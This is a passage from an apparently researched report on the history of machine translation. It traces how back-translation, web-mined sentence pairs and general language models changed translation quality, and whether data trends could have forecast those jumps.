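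3. Pair each machine-made English sentence with the original German one.
4. Train the English–German system on the real and synthetic pairs together.

The English side contains mistakes, but the German side, which the system learns to produce, is real German.

The contest supplied 160 million German sentences, and the group back-translated 3.6 million of them, which took about a week on one graphics processor. This raised scores by about 3 points for English into German and 3.7 for German into English.

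Back-translation put the neural system ahead of the statistical one. On the 2015 English–German test, the neural system scored 23.6 without back-translation and 26.5 with it, while the statistical system scored 24.4. From German to English, the neural system's score rose from 26.7 to 30.4, against 29.3 for a phrase-based system. The text used for back-translation was already in the contest's archive of news articles from 2007 to 2014.

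The quality of the back-translations mattered surprisingly little. Making them with a system that scored 28.3 instead of 22.3 improved the final English–German system by only 0.6 points. Adding more back-translations also soon brought little gain. In the 2016 Czech–English system, the first 2.5 million synthetic pairs raised the score from 25.3 to 29.4, and another 7.5 million raised it only to 30.1.

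Someone tracking data in 2014 would have counted parallel and monolingual text separately and put a low value on more monolingual text, since the measured gain from each doubling was small. Back-translation then let developers use some of that monolingual text as parallel training data. Burlot and Yvon (2019), in *Using Monolingual Data in Neural Machine Translation*, confirmed that back-translation is very effective, though it still leaves much of the available text unused.

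### Predicting large systems from small ones

Learning curves became much better forecasting tools once the method had settled. Gordon, Duh and Kaplan (2021), in *Data and Parameter Scaling Laws for Neural Machine Translation*, trained many networks of different sizes on random samples of German, Russian and Chinese parallel text paired with English. The full sets had 28 to 51 million sentence pairs. They measured the loss L, which is high when a network gives the human translation a low probability. For networks large enough that data are the only limit, they found

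L = (D₀ / D)^α and BLEU ≈ C × e^(−kL),

where D is the amount of data, and D₀, α, C and k are constants for each language pair. The exponent α was between 0.35 and 0.43, so doubling the data cuts the loss by 22% to 26%.

When the group fitted the curve using only 3% to 6% of the data, the exponents changed by at most 0.026. A forecaster could therefore train a few small systems and predict roughly how a much larger one would do, which is more than was possible with the doubling rule of 2005. The group estimated that spending about $60,000 on new translations would roughly double the small Tagalog or Swahili collection and add 10 to 15 BLEU points.

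Below about 40,000 sentence pairs, the networks did worse than the curve until the researchers cut the vocabulary from 30,000 word pieces to 2,000.

All the networks were Transformers, a 2017 design that relies on attention throughout. The method works within one architecture and can't predict how the next one will perform.

### The claim of human parity

In March 2018, Hassan, Aue and colleagues announced in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* that a Microsoft system had reached the quality of professional translators. They defined parity as no statistically significant difference between human ratings of the machine's translations and of people's. They said that parity did not mean error-free translation and might not hold for other languages or subjects.

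The case for tracking data is stronger here than anywhere else in the period. The main source of training text was 15.8 million sentence pairs from the UN corpus, which the UN had officially released in 2016. But a plain Transformer trained on the contest's text scored 24.2, less than the best 2017 entry (26.4). Back-translation, new training methods and combining several networks raised the score to 27.9 without any more parallel text. In a separate experiment, 35 million well-chosen extra pairs added about 1.5 points, and 50 million did no better.

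Bilingual crowd workers then rated single sentences from 0 to 100, with at least 1,827 ratings for each set of translations.

| Translation | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's best combination | 69.0 |
| New human translation, made for the study | 68.5 |
| Google's output, corrected by people | 67.3 |
| Sogou, best system of the 2017 contest | 62.3 |
| The contest's own human translation | 62.1 |
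| Microsoft's online service | 56.0 |
| Google's online service | 54.1 |

Two groups re-examined the same translations. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, asked professional translators to choose between the human and machine versions. When judging how well single sentences conveyed the meaning, they chose the human version 86 times and the machine's 103 times, statistically a tie. With whole articles, they chose the human version 104 times and the machine's 74. The system translated each sentence separately, so it gave one phone app three different names in a six-sentence article. When judging only the quality of the English, the translators preferred the human version even in single sentences.

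Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, noticed that half the "Chinese" test sentences came from English news that people had translated into Chinese for the contest. Translated text tends to be simpler, so it is easier to translate back. Five judges, two of them professional translators, ranked the versions in context. On text originally in Chinese, they clearly preferred the human translation, and the professionals preferred it by a wider margin. On text originally in English, they ranked the machine slightly higher, but the difference was not significant.

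I think the replies are right that the system had not matched professional translators, but they don't change the size of the gain. In both Microsoft's ratings and Toral and colleagues' ranking, the new system was far ahead of Google's online service. If the earlier trend for Chinese had continued, scores would have reached human level only around 2030. The measures differ, but by 2018 experts needed whole articles or carefully chosen sentences to show that people were still better. Similar claims of human parity followed the 2019 contest, and *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) re-examined those too.

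### Were graphics processors the better sign?

If the text was old, the obvious alternative explanation for the jump is computing power. According to Wu and colleagues, attempts to learn translation with a single neural network go back to 1991 but had limited success. Graphics processors, chips designed for video games that also suit neural networks, later made large networks practical.

Sutskever and colleagues' network processed 1,700 words a second on one processor, which they found too slow. At that speed, training it on seven and a half passes through 652 million words would have taken 33 days. They used eight processors, which cut the time to about ten days. Google's basic English–French model of 2016 trained for six days on 96 processors, using about seven times as many processor-days as Sutskever and colleagues' network.

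Someone watching hardware in 2013 would also have known that neural networks had recently transformed speech and image recognition. Translation was a natural next candidate, since statistical methods had already spread from speech recognition to translation. A forecast made on this basis would have been right about the direction and closer on the date than any based on a list of corpora. But Robert Mercer's 1992 forecast used much the same reasoning and came true about a decade late.

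The size of a jump is also hard to predict from hardware. Processor prices would not have shown that Sutskever and colleagues could raise their score from 25.9 to 30.6 just by feeding in the source sentences backwards, or that back-translation would add about 3 points with a week of one processor's time.

Both of the report's forecasters, working in 2013, would have got this period wrong. The one extending the trend would have predicted another point or two a year. The one tracking data, if they knew Denkowski and colleagues' result, would have expected less than a point from doubling the French text and would have had no reason to expect more from German.

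Warning signs appeared once neural systems had their own scores. On the 2014 English–German test, Wu and colleagues list a neural system from 2015 at 16.5, another from 2016 at 20.6 and Google's at 24.6, against 20.7 for a phrase-based system. A chart of the best score each year would not have shown this climb until neural systems took the lead, but plotting neural systems separately would have given about a year's notice.

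## 2019 to 2022: sentence pairs mined from the web for hundreds of languages

Neural translation first beat older methods in languages with plenty of parallel text, but most of the world's 7,000 or so languages had almost none. Papiamento, a Creole language of the Caribbean, still had only about 5,000 public sentence pairs with English in 2022. But the web held 28 million sentences of Papiamento, and some of them had a matching English sentence on another page. The gains of this period came from software that could find such pairs.

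### Looking for translated pages

By 2019, researchers had been searching the web for translated text for about twenty years. *Parallel Strands* (Resnik, 1998) described STRAND, a program that found translated pages without any knowledge of either language. It used a search engine to find pages with links labelled, for example, "English" and "Spanish" close together. It then checked that the two linked pages had similar layouts, as translations usually do, and that long passages in one lined up with long passages in the other. Of 90 English–Spanish candidates, 24 were real translations. STRAND accepted 17, and 15 of those were correct. By 1999 the method had collected 2,491 pairs of English and French documents, about 1.5 million words per language (Resnik, *Mining the Web for Bilingual Text*).

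The Linguistic Data Consortium's search tool, BITS, compared the words on the pages instead. It used a dictionary of 10,000 entries to count how many words on one page had a translation in the corresponding part of the other. Ma and Cieri reported that BITS found over a million words of Thai–English text in a week but very little Urdu–English text, probably because there was little on the web.

Google worked on a much larger scale. In *Large Scale Parallel Document Mining for Machine Translation*, Uszkoreit, Ponte and colleagues (2010) started with 2.5 billion web pages in six languages. They translated every page into English with an ordinary statistical system and looked for pages that shared rare runs of five words. The job took 2,000 processors less than a day.

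The gain for French and Spanish, described earlier, was modest, and languages with less text gained more. Adding 272 million words to the 27.5 million words of Czech parallel text raised the score for translation into English from 16.5 to 23.3 on a 2009 news test. But the German score rose only 3.3 points, even though the German collection grew 71-fold, far more than the Czech one.

Uszkoreit and colleagues also tested how good the first translator had to be. They retrained the Czech one on about 3% of its data, which cut its score on one test from 21.6 to 12.6. The final system trained on the pages it matched still scored 28.8, compared with 29.3 when the translator had all its data. A little parallel text in a language was therefore enough to start finding more.

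Few others could afford to crawl the web. In *Dirt Cheap Web-Scale Parallel Text from the Common Crawl*, Smith, Koehn and colleagues (2013) instead used Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. They paired pages whose addresses differed only in a language name or code such as "fr". Processing 32 terabytes took under a day, cost about $500 and produced 10.2 million French–English segments, but only 52,000 for Urdu and 28,000 for Pashto.

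### Turning sentences into vectors

All these programs matched whole documents first, so they missed any sentence whose counterpart was on an unrelated page. In 2019 researchers began comparing sentences directly across the whole web. Schwenk, Wenzek and colleagues (2021), in *CCMatrix*, describe the method:

1. Train a translation network on many languages at once, with one encoder for all of them. The encoder they used, LASER, covers more than 90 languages. It turns each sentence into a vector of 1,024 numbers. The rest of the network has to produce the right translation whatever the input language, so sentences with the same meaning get similar vectors.
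2. Run the encoder on every sentence in the archive.
3. For each sentence, find the 16 closest sentences in the other language. The measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way.
4. Calculate the margin, which compares the pair with its neighbours. If a(x) is the average cosine between sentence x and its 16 neighbours, and a(y) is the same for y, then

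   margin(x, y) = cos(x, y) / [½ × (a(x) + a(y))].

5. Keep the pair if the margin is above about 1.06.

The margin is necessary because a cosine of 0.8 can be a strong match for one sentence and a weak one for another. A stock phrase on a hotel website has many near-copies, so its best match might have a cosine of 0.85 while its neighbours average 0.83. The margin is then 1.02, and the program drops the pair. A more unusual sentence might have a best match of only 0.75, but if its neighbours average 0.60, the margin is 1.25 and the program keeps the pair.

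Artetxe and Schwenk introduced this test in *Margin-based Parallel Corpus Mining with Multilingual Sentence Embeddings* (2018). In matching UN sentences back to their translations, it beat the best published precision by more than 30 percentage points. *Improving Multilingual Sentence Embedding using Bi-directional Dual Encoder with Additive Margin Softmax* (2019) reports a similar experiment, in which translation systems trained on re-matched UN text did as well as those trained on the original pairs.

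The computing was the hard part. Vectors for 71 billion sentences would fill 290 terabytes, so Schwenk and colleagues compressed them to about 4 terabytes. Comparing 2.5 billion Italian sentences with as many Portuguese ones required about six billion billion comparisons. One machine with eight graphics processors would have needed more than six months, so they split the work among many machines.

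### Billions of pairs

The collections grew quickly once the method worked.

| Collection | Sentences searched | Pairs found | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMatrix, July 2019 | 595 million | 135 million | 1,620 language pairs |
| CCMatrix, November 2019 | 32.7 billion | 4.5 billion | 38 languages |
| CCMatrix, 2021 | 71 billion | 10.8 billion | 90 languages |
| NLLB, 2022 | 21.5 billion in English alone | 1.1 billion | 148 languages |

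*WikiMatrix* (2019) took its sentence pairs from Wikipedia. *CCMatrix* (Schwenk, Wenzek and colleagues, 2019) used Common Crawl instead, and its 2021 edition added more crawls and languages. Over the same years, ParaCrawl, a European project, mined the web for the EU's official languages. It kept the older approach of matching documents before sentences and mostly paired each language with English.

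Schwenk and colleagues tested CCMatrix by training translation systems on its mined pairs alone, without the human-made collections that the WMT contest supplied. For English–German and English–Russian, these systems beat the best single systems of the 2019 contest by more than 4 BLEU points, but only equalled the best entries overall, which combined the contest's text with back-translation. For languages that already had plenty of parallel text, mining therefore reached the same quality without the human-made collections.

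### What mined text added in smaller languages

LASER worked badly for many smaller languages. *No Language Left Behind* (Costa-jussà, Cross and colleagues, 2022) reports that LASER picked the wrong English match for 93% of Burmese test sentences.

Meta's NLLB project aimed to cover about 200 languages. The researchers kept an improved LASER as a teacher and trained smaller student encoders, each for one language or a few related ones, instead of retraining one huge encoder. A student for Sicilian, for example, learned to give each sentence the vector that the teacher gave its English translation. A few thousand sentence pairs could be enough if the student also learned from a similar language with more data, such as Italian. The Burmese error rate fell to 0.9%.

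Costa-jussà and colleagues then isolated the effect of the mined text. For each language, they trained two translators into English with the same design, one on the existing public pairs and one on those pairs plus the mined ones. The scores below use the same English reference sentences for every language. The last column shows the gain expected at Och's 2005 rate of 2.5 points per doubling of parallel text.

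| Language | Web sentences | Public pairs | Mined pairs | BLEU before | BLEU after | Gain | Gain at Och's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papiamento | 28M | 5,000 | 7.3M | 0 | 40.9 | 40.9 | 26.3 |
| Sundanese | 8.2M | 32,300 | 6.1M | 1.5 | 28.5 | 27.0 | 18.9 |
| Javanese | 27.2M | 86,000 | 8.5M | 11.1 | 31.2 | 20.1 | 16.6 |
| Maori | 3.8M | 45,000 | 3.2M | 5.6 | 20.5 | 14.9 | 15.4 |
| Waray (Philippines) | 26.9M | 331,000 | 4.9M | 26.5 | 36.5 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
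| Kabyle (Algeria) | 3.4M | 72,000 | 3.1M | 1.2 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 13.7 |
| Tagalog | 89M | 1.3M | 33M | 40.2 | 43.8 | 3.6 | 11.8 |
| Sango (Central Africa) | 0.6M | 282,000 | 1.9M | 4.8 | 5.3 | 0.5 | 7.4 |
| Fijian | 1.5M | 667,000 | 2.2M | 15.0 | 14.6 | −0.4 | 5.3 |

These are some of the largest gains in the history of machine translation, though the experiment exaggerates the biggest ones. Every system had the same twelve-layer encoder and decoder, however much data it was trained on. Sennrich and Zhang had already shown that, on a small collection, a network with unsuitable settings can score zero where a tuned network does tolerably well. Each system was also trained on only one language pair. A network trained on many languages at once would have learned some Papiamento from Spanish and Portuguese even without mined text.

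African languages gained less. Across 44 of them, the average score rose from 11.0 to 14.8. Costa-jussà and colleagues had trouble finding enough monolingual text in these languages to mine for sentence pairs.

Their final system, a single network for 202 languages, scored 44% higher on BLEU than the previous best. That figure includes changes to the network as well as new data. Experiments on a fixed collection of 864 million examples in 53 languages give an idea of what the network contributed. They used chrF++, a score that compares strings of letters as well as words:

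- **A bigger network.** Going from 615 million to 1.3 billion adjustable numbers added 1.8 points when translating out of English and 2.6 when translating into it.
- **A mixture of experts.** This design has many sub-networks, of which each word uses only two. At the larger size, it added 0.6 points out of English and nothing into English, and made the languages with the least data slightly worse. The team then altered the design and reported better results for smaller languages.

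BLEU and chrF++ points aren't interchangeable, but a change of 2 or 3 points is small compared with the gains for Javanese or Maori. For languages with little parallel text and a lot of web text, most of the improvement probably came from the mined pairs. For Tagalog, the network may well have mattered as much as the mined pairs.

### Does the amount of text predict quality?

Costa-jussà and colleagues give complete figures for 20 Malayo-Polynesian, Creole and Berber languages. These languages can be ranked by amount of text and by final score. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

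| Ranking made from | Compared with | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Public sentence pairs before mining | Final score | 0.56 |
| Web sentences in the language | Final score | 0.97 |
| Web sentences divided by public pairs | Gain from mining | 0.87 |

Ranking the 20 languages by their monolingual web text would have predicted almost the whole order. Parallel text alone would have put Papiamento last, but it finished third. The ratio of web text to existing sentence pairs also predicts fairly well which languages would gain most, because it measures how much mining could multiply the data.

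The counts of web text come from the team's own cleaned collection, so a forecaster would have had to make a rougher count from public archives. All the scores are for translation into English, which is easier than translation into a language with little text. A ranking also hides large differences in score. Kabyle and Samoan had about the same amount of web text, 3.4 and 3.5 million sentences, but Kabyle scored 6.2 and Samoan 25.6.

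### Wrong languages and machine-made text

Critics of mined text most often say that much of it is wrong. Julia Kreutzer and colleagues argued this in a 2022 audit of web collections, which Costa-jussà and colleagues cite when they concede that such data are often noisy and hard to validate.

Smith and colleagues had found both problems in 2013. They checked 200 random pairs in each of three big languages, and about 80% were good translations, but 22% of the correct German pairs looked machine-translated. For smaller languages they relied on software that guesses a text's language. It confirmed the language of both sentences in 63% of French pairs, 31% of Urdu pairs, 6% of Telugu pairs and 3% of Kurdish pairs. The software does poorly on short segments, so the true figures were probably higher, but the gap between large and small languages is wide.

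The NLLB figures show a similar warning sign. Mining produced more Sango pairs (1.9 million) than there were Sango sentences to search (645,000), so the program must have matched many sentences several times. The same is true of at least five other languages among the 20, including Fijian, and none of these six gained more than 5.6 points. Repeated matches can be correct, since a sentence can have several good translations, but they add less than new sentences would.

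Filtering is the usual remedy for bad pairs, and it works well for big languages. Artetxe and Schwenk used their margin to filter ParaCrawl's English–German pairs, and a system trained on the result scored 31.2, more than a point above the best official filtered version. For CCMatrix, Schwenk and colleagues ran two language identifiers on every sentence and threw it out if they disagreed or were unsure.

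Filtering works less well for small languages, because it can only remove text. Costa-jussà and colleagues name the lack of monolingual text as the main limit on mining, and every round of cleaning reduces it further. For a language with 23,000 sentences on the web, such as Tamashek in Latin script, strict filtering leaves almost nothing and loose filtering keeps the errors.

Machine-translated text is harder to filter out, since a fluent machine translation looks like a good match. *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (2024) searched CCMatrix for such text, using the number of languages in which a sentence appears as a clue. In 2022, text in small languages was less likely to be machine-translated because most commercial translation services did not yet cover those languages, but the English or French side of a mined pair could still be machine output.

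### From 200 languages to 1,600

In 2022, Google researchers instead relied mostly on monolingual text, aiming to cover about 1,000 languages. According to *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, March 2026), their work showed that this was possible but did not lead to a lasting system. The paper also describes Meta's successor to NLLB, which is built on a general language model and translates from 1,600 languages and into about 1,200 with at least some success. The team estimates that the number of languages machine translation systems can translate from well enough has risen from about 200 to more than 400.

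For many of the 1,600 languages, the only parallel text is the Bible, which exists in over 2,000 languages, with numbered verses that make matching trivial. Resnik's 1998 paper already listed religious texts among parallel collections, so these translations had been available to researchers for 28 years.

Mined text now plays a small part. The new training set has only about 100,000 newly mined pairs, in about 60 languages, but more than 100 million back-translated sentences in over 2,000. In trial runs, with results grouped by amount of data, the mined pairs changed average scores by at most 0.2 chrF++ points. Back-translation added about 4 points when translating into the languages with the least data. The mined set was too small for a fair comparison, but the results show that researchers had found another use for the same kind of web pages.

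Alastruey and colleagues also compared translation quality with the amount of parallel text in 1,560 languages, leaving out mined and synthetic pairs. Quality rises noticeably at about 40,000 pairs, roughly a Bible plus one other source, and again at about a million. There are many exceptions among the languages with the least text. Some with fewer than 1,000 pairs do as well as languages with far more, probably because they closely resemble a major language. A few languages with over a million pairs do badly, and the team suspects poor or very narrow data, rare scripts, or text labeled as the wrong language.

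The test was the Gospel of John, and the training data included other parts of the Bible, so the scores overstate translation quality for languages with little other training data. Even so, the exceptions suggest that a forecaster should also consider which big language a small one resembles.

### What a forecaster could have said

Most of these languages had no regular scores before 2021, so there was no trend to extrapolate. The new systems therefore can't count as jumps by the definition used here, however large the gains look.

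The results of tracking data depended on what one counted as data. The web had held text in many languages for years. Buck, Heafield and van Ooyen, in *N-gram Counts and Language Models from the Common Crawl*, found 73 languages with at least a gigabyte of text each in the crawls of 2012 and 2013. Nobody knows how much of the text that NLLB used was already online then, and CCMatrix searched crawls from December 2017 onwards. But Google's experiment in 2010 had already shown that the web had enough text for some mining.

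The pages became parallel text only when someone had a way to match their sentences, so the new data came from an advance in algorithms. That advance depended on the previous one, neural translation, because LASER's vectors come from the encoder of a neural translation network. Comparing billions of these vectors also takes graphics processors. A list of the parallel collections available in 2018 would have missed CCMatrix, which had not yet been mined from the web.

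This makes the date hard to forecast. A reader of Google's 2010 paper could have expected mined text to transform translation for smaller languages within a few years, since even a poor translator was good enough to start the search, but it took until 2022. The wait was much shorter after Artetxe and Schwenk published the margin test in November 2018. CCMatrix came out one year after that paper, and NLLB three and a half years after it. But a forecaster who relied on the margin test would have been following research papers rather than data.

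The ranking of languages by how much they would gain was much easier to foresee. A forecaster in 2018 could have predicted that languages with a lot of web text but few sentence pairs, such as Javanese, would gain most, and that Fijian and Sango would gain little.

Forecasts of the size of the gains would have been only partly accurate. Och's old rate gives almost exactly the right gain for Maori and Waray. The result is 8 to 15 points too low for Sundanese and Papiamento, which started with almost nothing, and 6 to 9 points too high for Fijian, Sango, Tagalog and Kabyle. The calculation also requires the number of mined pairs, which nobody could have known before running the search.

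## 2022 to 2026: general language models that translate

Mined parallel text came from people looking for translations, whereas general language models learned to translate almost as a by-product. Developers first train these models to predict the next word of whatever text they can collect. By 2025, such models were beating commercial translation engines in the yearly WMT contest, and no new collection of parallel text had preceded the change.

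A text predictor can learn to translate if some of its training pages contain the same sentence in two languages. When an English sentence comes just before its French translation, the model predicts the French words better if it uses the English ones, so training pushes it towards translating. After training, a user can type "English:", a sentence and then "French:", and the model continues with a translation.

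### The parallel text hidden in PaLM's training data

PaLM, a Google model of 2022 with 540 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), could translate although its developers had not deliberately given it any parallel text. Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, looked for translations that had got into its training data by accident. Half of those 780 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) were social media conversations, and another 27% were web pages. The search covered English paired with 44 other languages:

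1. A program cut the text into passages of up to 2,048 tokens and labelled the language of each token. A passage counted as bilingual if it had a stretch of English and a stretch of another language. This was true of 1.4% of passages.
2. Within each bilingual passage, the program matched sentences by their vectors, much as in the mining of CCMatrix, and kept the pairs that were close enough.

The search found more than 30 million sentence pairs, in 0.34% of the passages. Every language had thousands of pairs, and the biggest had more than a million. The true number is higher, because the search ignored pairs without English and translations of single words or phrases. Even so, CCMatrix had 10.8 billion pairs, about 360 times as many as the search found.

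Most of the bilingual passages contained no translation. The researchers read 100 English–French passages and found translations in 20 and loosely related content in another 20. Most of the rest contained foreign names and titles, conversations in which people switched languages, or unrelated texts on the same page.

The accidental pairs were good, though. An ordinary French–English translation model trained on 3.3 million of them scored 37.3 BLEU, compared with 38.1 for one trained on the same number of pairs from the WMT contest.

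### What happened when the pairs were gone

To measure how much these pairs mattered, Briakou and colleagues trained small versions of PaLM, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, on the same amount of text in four mixtures. They first replaced the passages containing translations (0.5% of the text) with other bilingual passages. They then replaced all bilingual passages with passages in one foreign language each, and finally replaced all foreign-language text with English. The table shows BLEU scores for translation into English from French, German, Spanish and Italian, with no example translations in the prompt.

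| Training text | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 12.5 | 24.0 |
| No translation pairs | 5.1 | 22.2 |
| No bilingual passages | 3.9 | 22.4 |
| English only | 1.1 | 17.3 |

Without the translation pairs, the small model lost more than half of its score and the larger one less than a tenth. With five example translations in the prompt, the small model lost 5.9 points and the larger one 3.0. The larger model could therefore learn to translate from much weaker evidence of how two languages correspond. The English-only version could translate a little, but only from languages in the Latin alphabet, and probably with the help of foreign text that the language labels had missed.

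The filtering was imperfect, so some translations must have remained in the data. The researchers also think they undertrained the 8-billion-parameter model, because they gave both sizes the same amount of text. Nobody repeated the test on the full PaLM, which is 67 times the size of that model. If the pattern continued, the accidental pairs mattered less in the full PaLM, but two sizes are too few to estimate how much less.

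PaLM's measured translation ability also depended on the wording of the request. Asked to translate out of English without examples, using a standard label such as "French:", it wrote in the right language only 69% of the time. Using the language's own name ("Français:") raised this to 97% and added an average of 14 points on the letter-based score chrF. With five examples in the prompt, the choice of label made no difference. Testing PaLM with the standard label and without examples would therefore have made it seem a much worse translator than it was.

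### One grammar book

Some languages are almost absent from the web, so a general model can't have learned them by accident. One is Kalamang, spoken in Indonesian New Guinea. In a test called Machine Translation from One Book, a model receives teaching material on Kalamang in its prompt and has to translate between Kalamang and English. *Cartridges* (2025) describes the material as a grammar of the language, a bilingual word list and 375 sentence pairs.

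If a model could learn from the grammar's explanations, a lack of parallel text would no longer be the main limit on translating small languages, because linguists have written grammars for many of them. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (2024) tested this by comparing prompts that contained only the book's example sentences with their translations, only its explanations, or the whole book.

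Almost all the improvement came from the example sentences. The results were similar for Nepali and Guarani. A small translation model trained on the same examples did about as well as the large model with the book in its prompt. For one sentence about coconut leaves, the large model got the leaves mostly right only when given the examples alone, and it did worst with the whole book. With the whole book, it also wrote "He/She" where the reference had a single pronoun, as grammars do for languages that use one word for both. None of the researchers spoke Kalamang, so they could examine the quality of individual translations only into English.

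So the models still needed parallel text, but a few hundred sentence pairs were enough to be of some use. In Germann's Tamil experiment of 2000, 24,000 translated words had produced nearly unreadable output.

### The contests of 2023 to 2025

WMT's organisers subtitled their 2023 report "LLMs are here but not quite there yet", where LLM means large language model (cited in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, 2026). The next report, *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024), was subtitled "The LLM Era is Here but MT is Not Solved Yet".

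By then the best systems were hard to tell apart. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) re-examined part of the 2024 contest and found no significant differences among seven of the eight systems in the official human ratings. The machine translations also had fewer accuracy errors than the human reference translation.

For 2025 the organisers chose harder texts, gave them to the systems as whole documents and had professional annotators mark the errors. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, 2025) covers 60 systems, 36 of them submitted by participants. *WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark* (Dranch, 2025), a summary by one of the report's co-authors, lists Gemini 2.5 with the most wins, followed by OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Google Translate, DeepL and Yandex scored below the large language models on every task. Lingohub, which sells localisation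 software, places Gemini 2.5 Pro in the top group for 14 of 16 language pairs.

Developers of dedicated translation systems also increasingly started from a general model and trained it further on translation. In July 2025 Qwen (2025), Alibaba's AI team, released a translator for 92 languages, built on its general model Qwen3 with "trillions" of tokens of multilingual and translation text. Tencent, another Chinese company, released translation models with only 7 billion parameters. The Decoder's *Tencent open sources two high performing translation models* reports that they beat GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in most cases in Tencent's own tests. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro took the top two places in WMT's human evaluation, so company tests like these deserve some caution.

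### The 2026 contest

The latest contest had 23 translation directions and 48 systems with human ratings. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) recalculated the results for 16 directions from the published ratings, which run from 0 to 100. Human translation from scratch came first. The six strongest machine entries were Gemini 3.1 Pro, TRIVE, Wayfinder, Lumen, GPT-5.5 and UvA-MT.

Human-corrected machine output came eighth, below all six, when every rated passage counted equally, but second when every document did. The rankings differed because each spoken document was a single passage, so speech made up about a fifth of the passages but two thirds of the documents. Human translations were available for only six of the 16 translation directions.

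UvA-MT, from the University of Amsterdam, shows what general models could do when the entrant added computation but no data or translation training. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, had Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 translate each document eight times, each time asking for a better version than the last. Gemini then compared the versions in pairs, in both orders, and the group submitted the one with the most wins.

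Kanojia's group produced the clearest comparison between general and dedicated models, partly by accident. They wanted machine translations good enough to replace human references, so they had seven models translate every document and used automatic scores to choose among the results. The organisers then had people rate the chosen translations like any other entry.

- Where the choice came from GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, it averaged 81.4, and the six strongest entries scored between 80.5 and 83.5 on the same passages.
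- Where it came from one of five smaller open models, most of them specialised for translation, it averaged 65.2, and the six strongest entries scored between 79.6 and 82.5.

The strongest entries did about equally well on both groups, so the second set of documents wasn't much harder. The margin of 14 to 17 points is large, but it is over small models, with at most 32 billion parameters. The passages are also ones where the small models' translations had received better automatic scores, and those scores were unreliable. TranslateGemma, a dedicated Google model, had the best average automatic score, but people rated its chosen documents at 54.1, compared with 80.9 for Gemini's.

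Being a general model was no advantage in itself. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) ranked the entries automatically and placed Wayfinder, Lumen and GPT-5.5 near the top and small general models, such as Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters, near the bottom.

The WMT contest had also moved towards what general models do well. It now asked entrants to follow glossaries, keep the formatting of web pages and reproduce spellings like "yuhuuuuuu". About 83% of the documents in Kanojia and colleagues' 16 directions came with a video or screenshots, which the raters could see. A system that only translates text can't use any of this, which probably explains part of why it did worse.

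### Dedicated systems and smaller languages in late 2026

The gap had narrowed by November 2026, when Tencent released its third generation of translators. *Hy-MT3* (2026) scores them and general models from 0 to 100, using two AI models as judges. The first two columns below are for translation between English and other languages.

| System | 33 languages | 64 lower-resource languages | WMT 2026 test |
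|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (general) | 95.1 | 95.1 | 89.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (general) | 95.2 | 93.8 | 89.5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (general) | 94.6 | 94.1 | 87.1 |
| Hy-MT3, 30 billion parameters (dedicated) | 94.8 | 92.7 | 85.6 |
| Hy-MT2, 30 billion parameters (dedicated) | 92.1 | 67.8 | 73.0 |
| Microsoft Translator (commercial engine) | 89.1 | 79.4 | 66.5 |

The three general models reasoned at length before answering, while Hy-MT3 replied directly and used only about 3 billion of its parameters for each word. It had the highest average among models that replied directly. Its predecessor covered 38 languages and did badly on the other 64. Extending coverage to all 102 removed most of that deficit.

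Differences of a point or two in this table mean little. Tencent designed the scoring method, and one of the judges was a DeepSeek model that was also being scored and ranked first overall. With a different AI judge, it ranked fourth. The 33- and 64-language columns also use sentences published in 2022, which may be in the training data of general models trained on the web.

But the table and the human ratings together suggest that translations for dozens of languages with modest amounts of text are now nearly as good as those for the major languages. In the 2026 contest, people rated Kanojia's chosen translations at 81.0 in Armenian and 78.4 in Kazakh, and most of those translations came from the two general models.

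Automatic scores need care here. Kanojia and colleagues found that an earlier version of their selection had picked text in the wrong language, nearly always fluent Russian, for 54 of 198 Kazakh documents. The older scoring programs rated good Russian above correct Kazakh.

Machine translation still covers far fewer than the world's 7,000 languages. Google Translate supports close to 250 (Colliander, 2026, *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden*). For many of the rest, people are still assembling text one language at a time. *The Constitution Speaks Nheengatu* (2026), for example, presents an open translator and a method of building a corpus for an Amazonian language.

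### A straight line to one second per word

In 2022 Translated, a translation company in Rome, published its own trend extrapolation, *This Is the Speed at Which We Are Approaching Singularity in AI*. It measures progress by time to edit, the number of seconds per word that a professional needs to check and correct a machine translation. The data come from more than 2 billion edits that 136,000 freelance translators made in the company's editing program.

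The average fell from about 3.5 seconds in 2015 to 2 seconds in January 2023, according to The Next Web (2023). Translated expected it to reach 1 second in around five years. One second is roughly how long a top professional takes to check a good translation by a colleague, so the company called this point the "singularity". At the 2015 to 2023 rate of about 0.2 seconds a year, the average would reach 1 second in early 2028. MultiLingual's *Research from Translated projects that MT is nearing human-like levels of performance* reported the date as within about six years.

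The trend line shows no visible drop when neural translation arrived. Translated had expected a drop with each new type of model, and suggested that none was visible because translators switched to new systems at different times, which spread out the effect. On this measure, someone extending the trend in 2015 would have made good predictions for a period in which contest scores jumped.

The company explains the straight line by the same logarithmic law, applied to resources that grow exponentially. Its figures suggest that data contributed least. It estimated that the number of translated words grew by 6.2% a year, doubling every eleven and a half years. Computing power doubled every two years, and training algorithms became 44 times as efficient between 2012 and 2019, doubling in efficiency about every 15 months.

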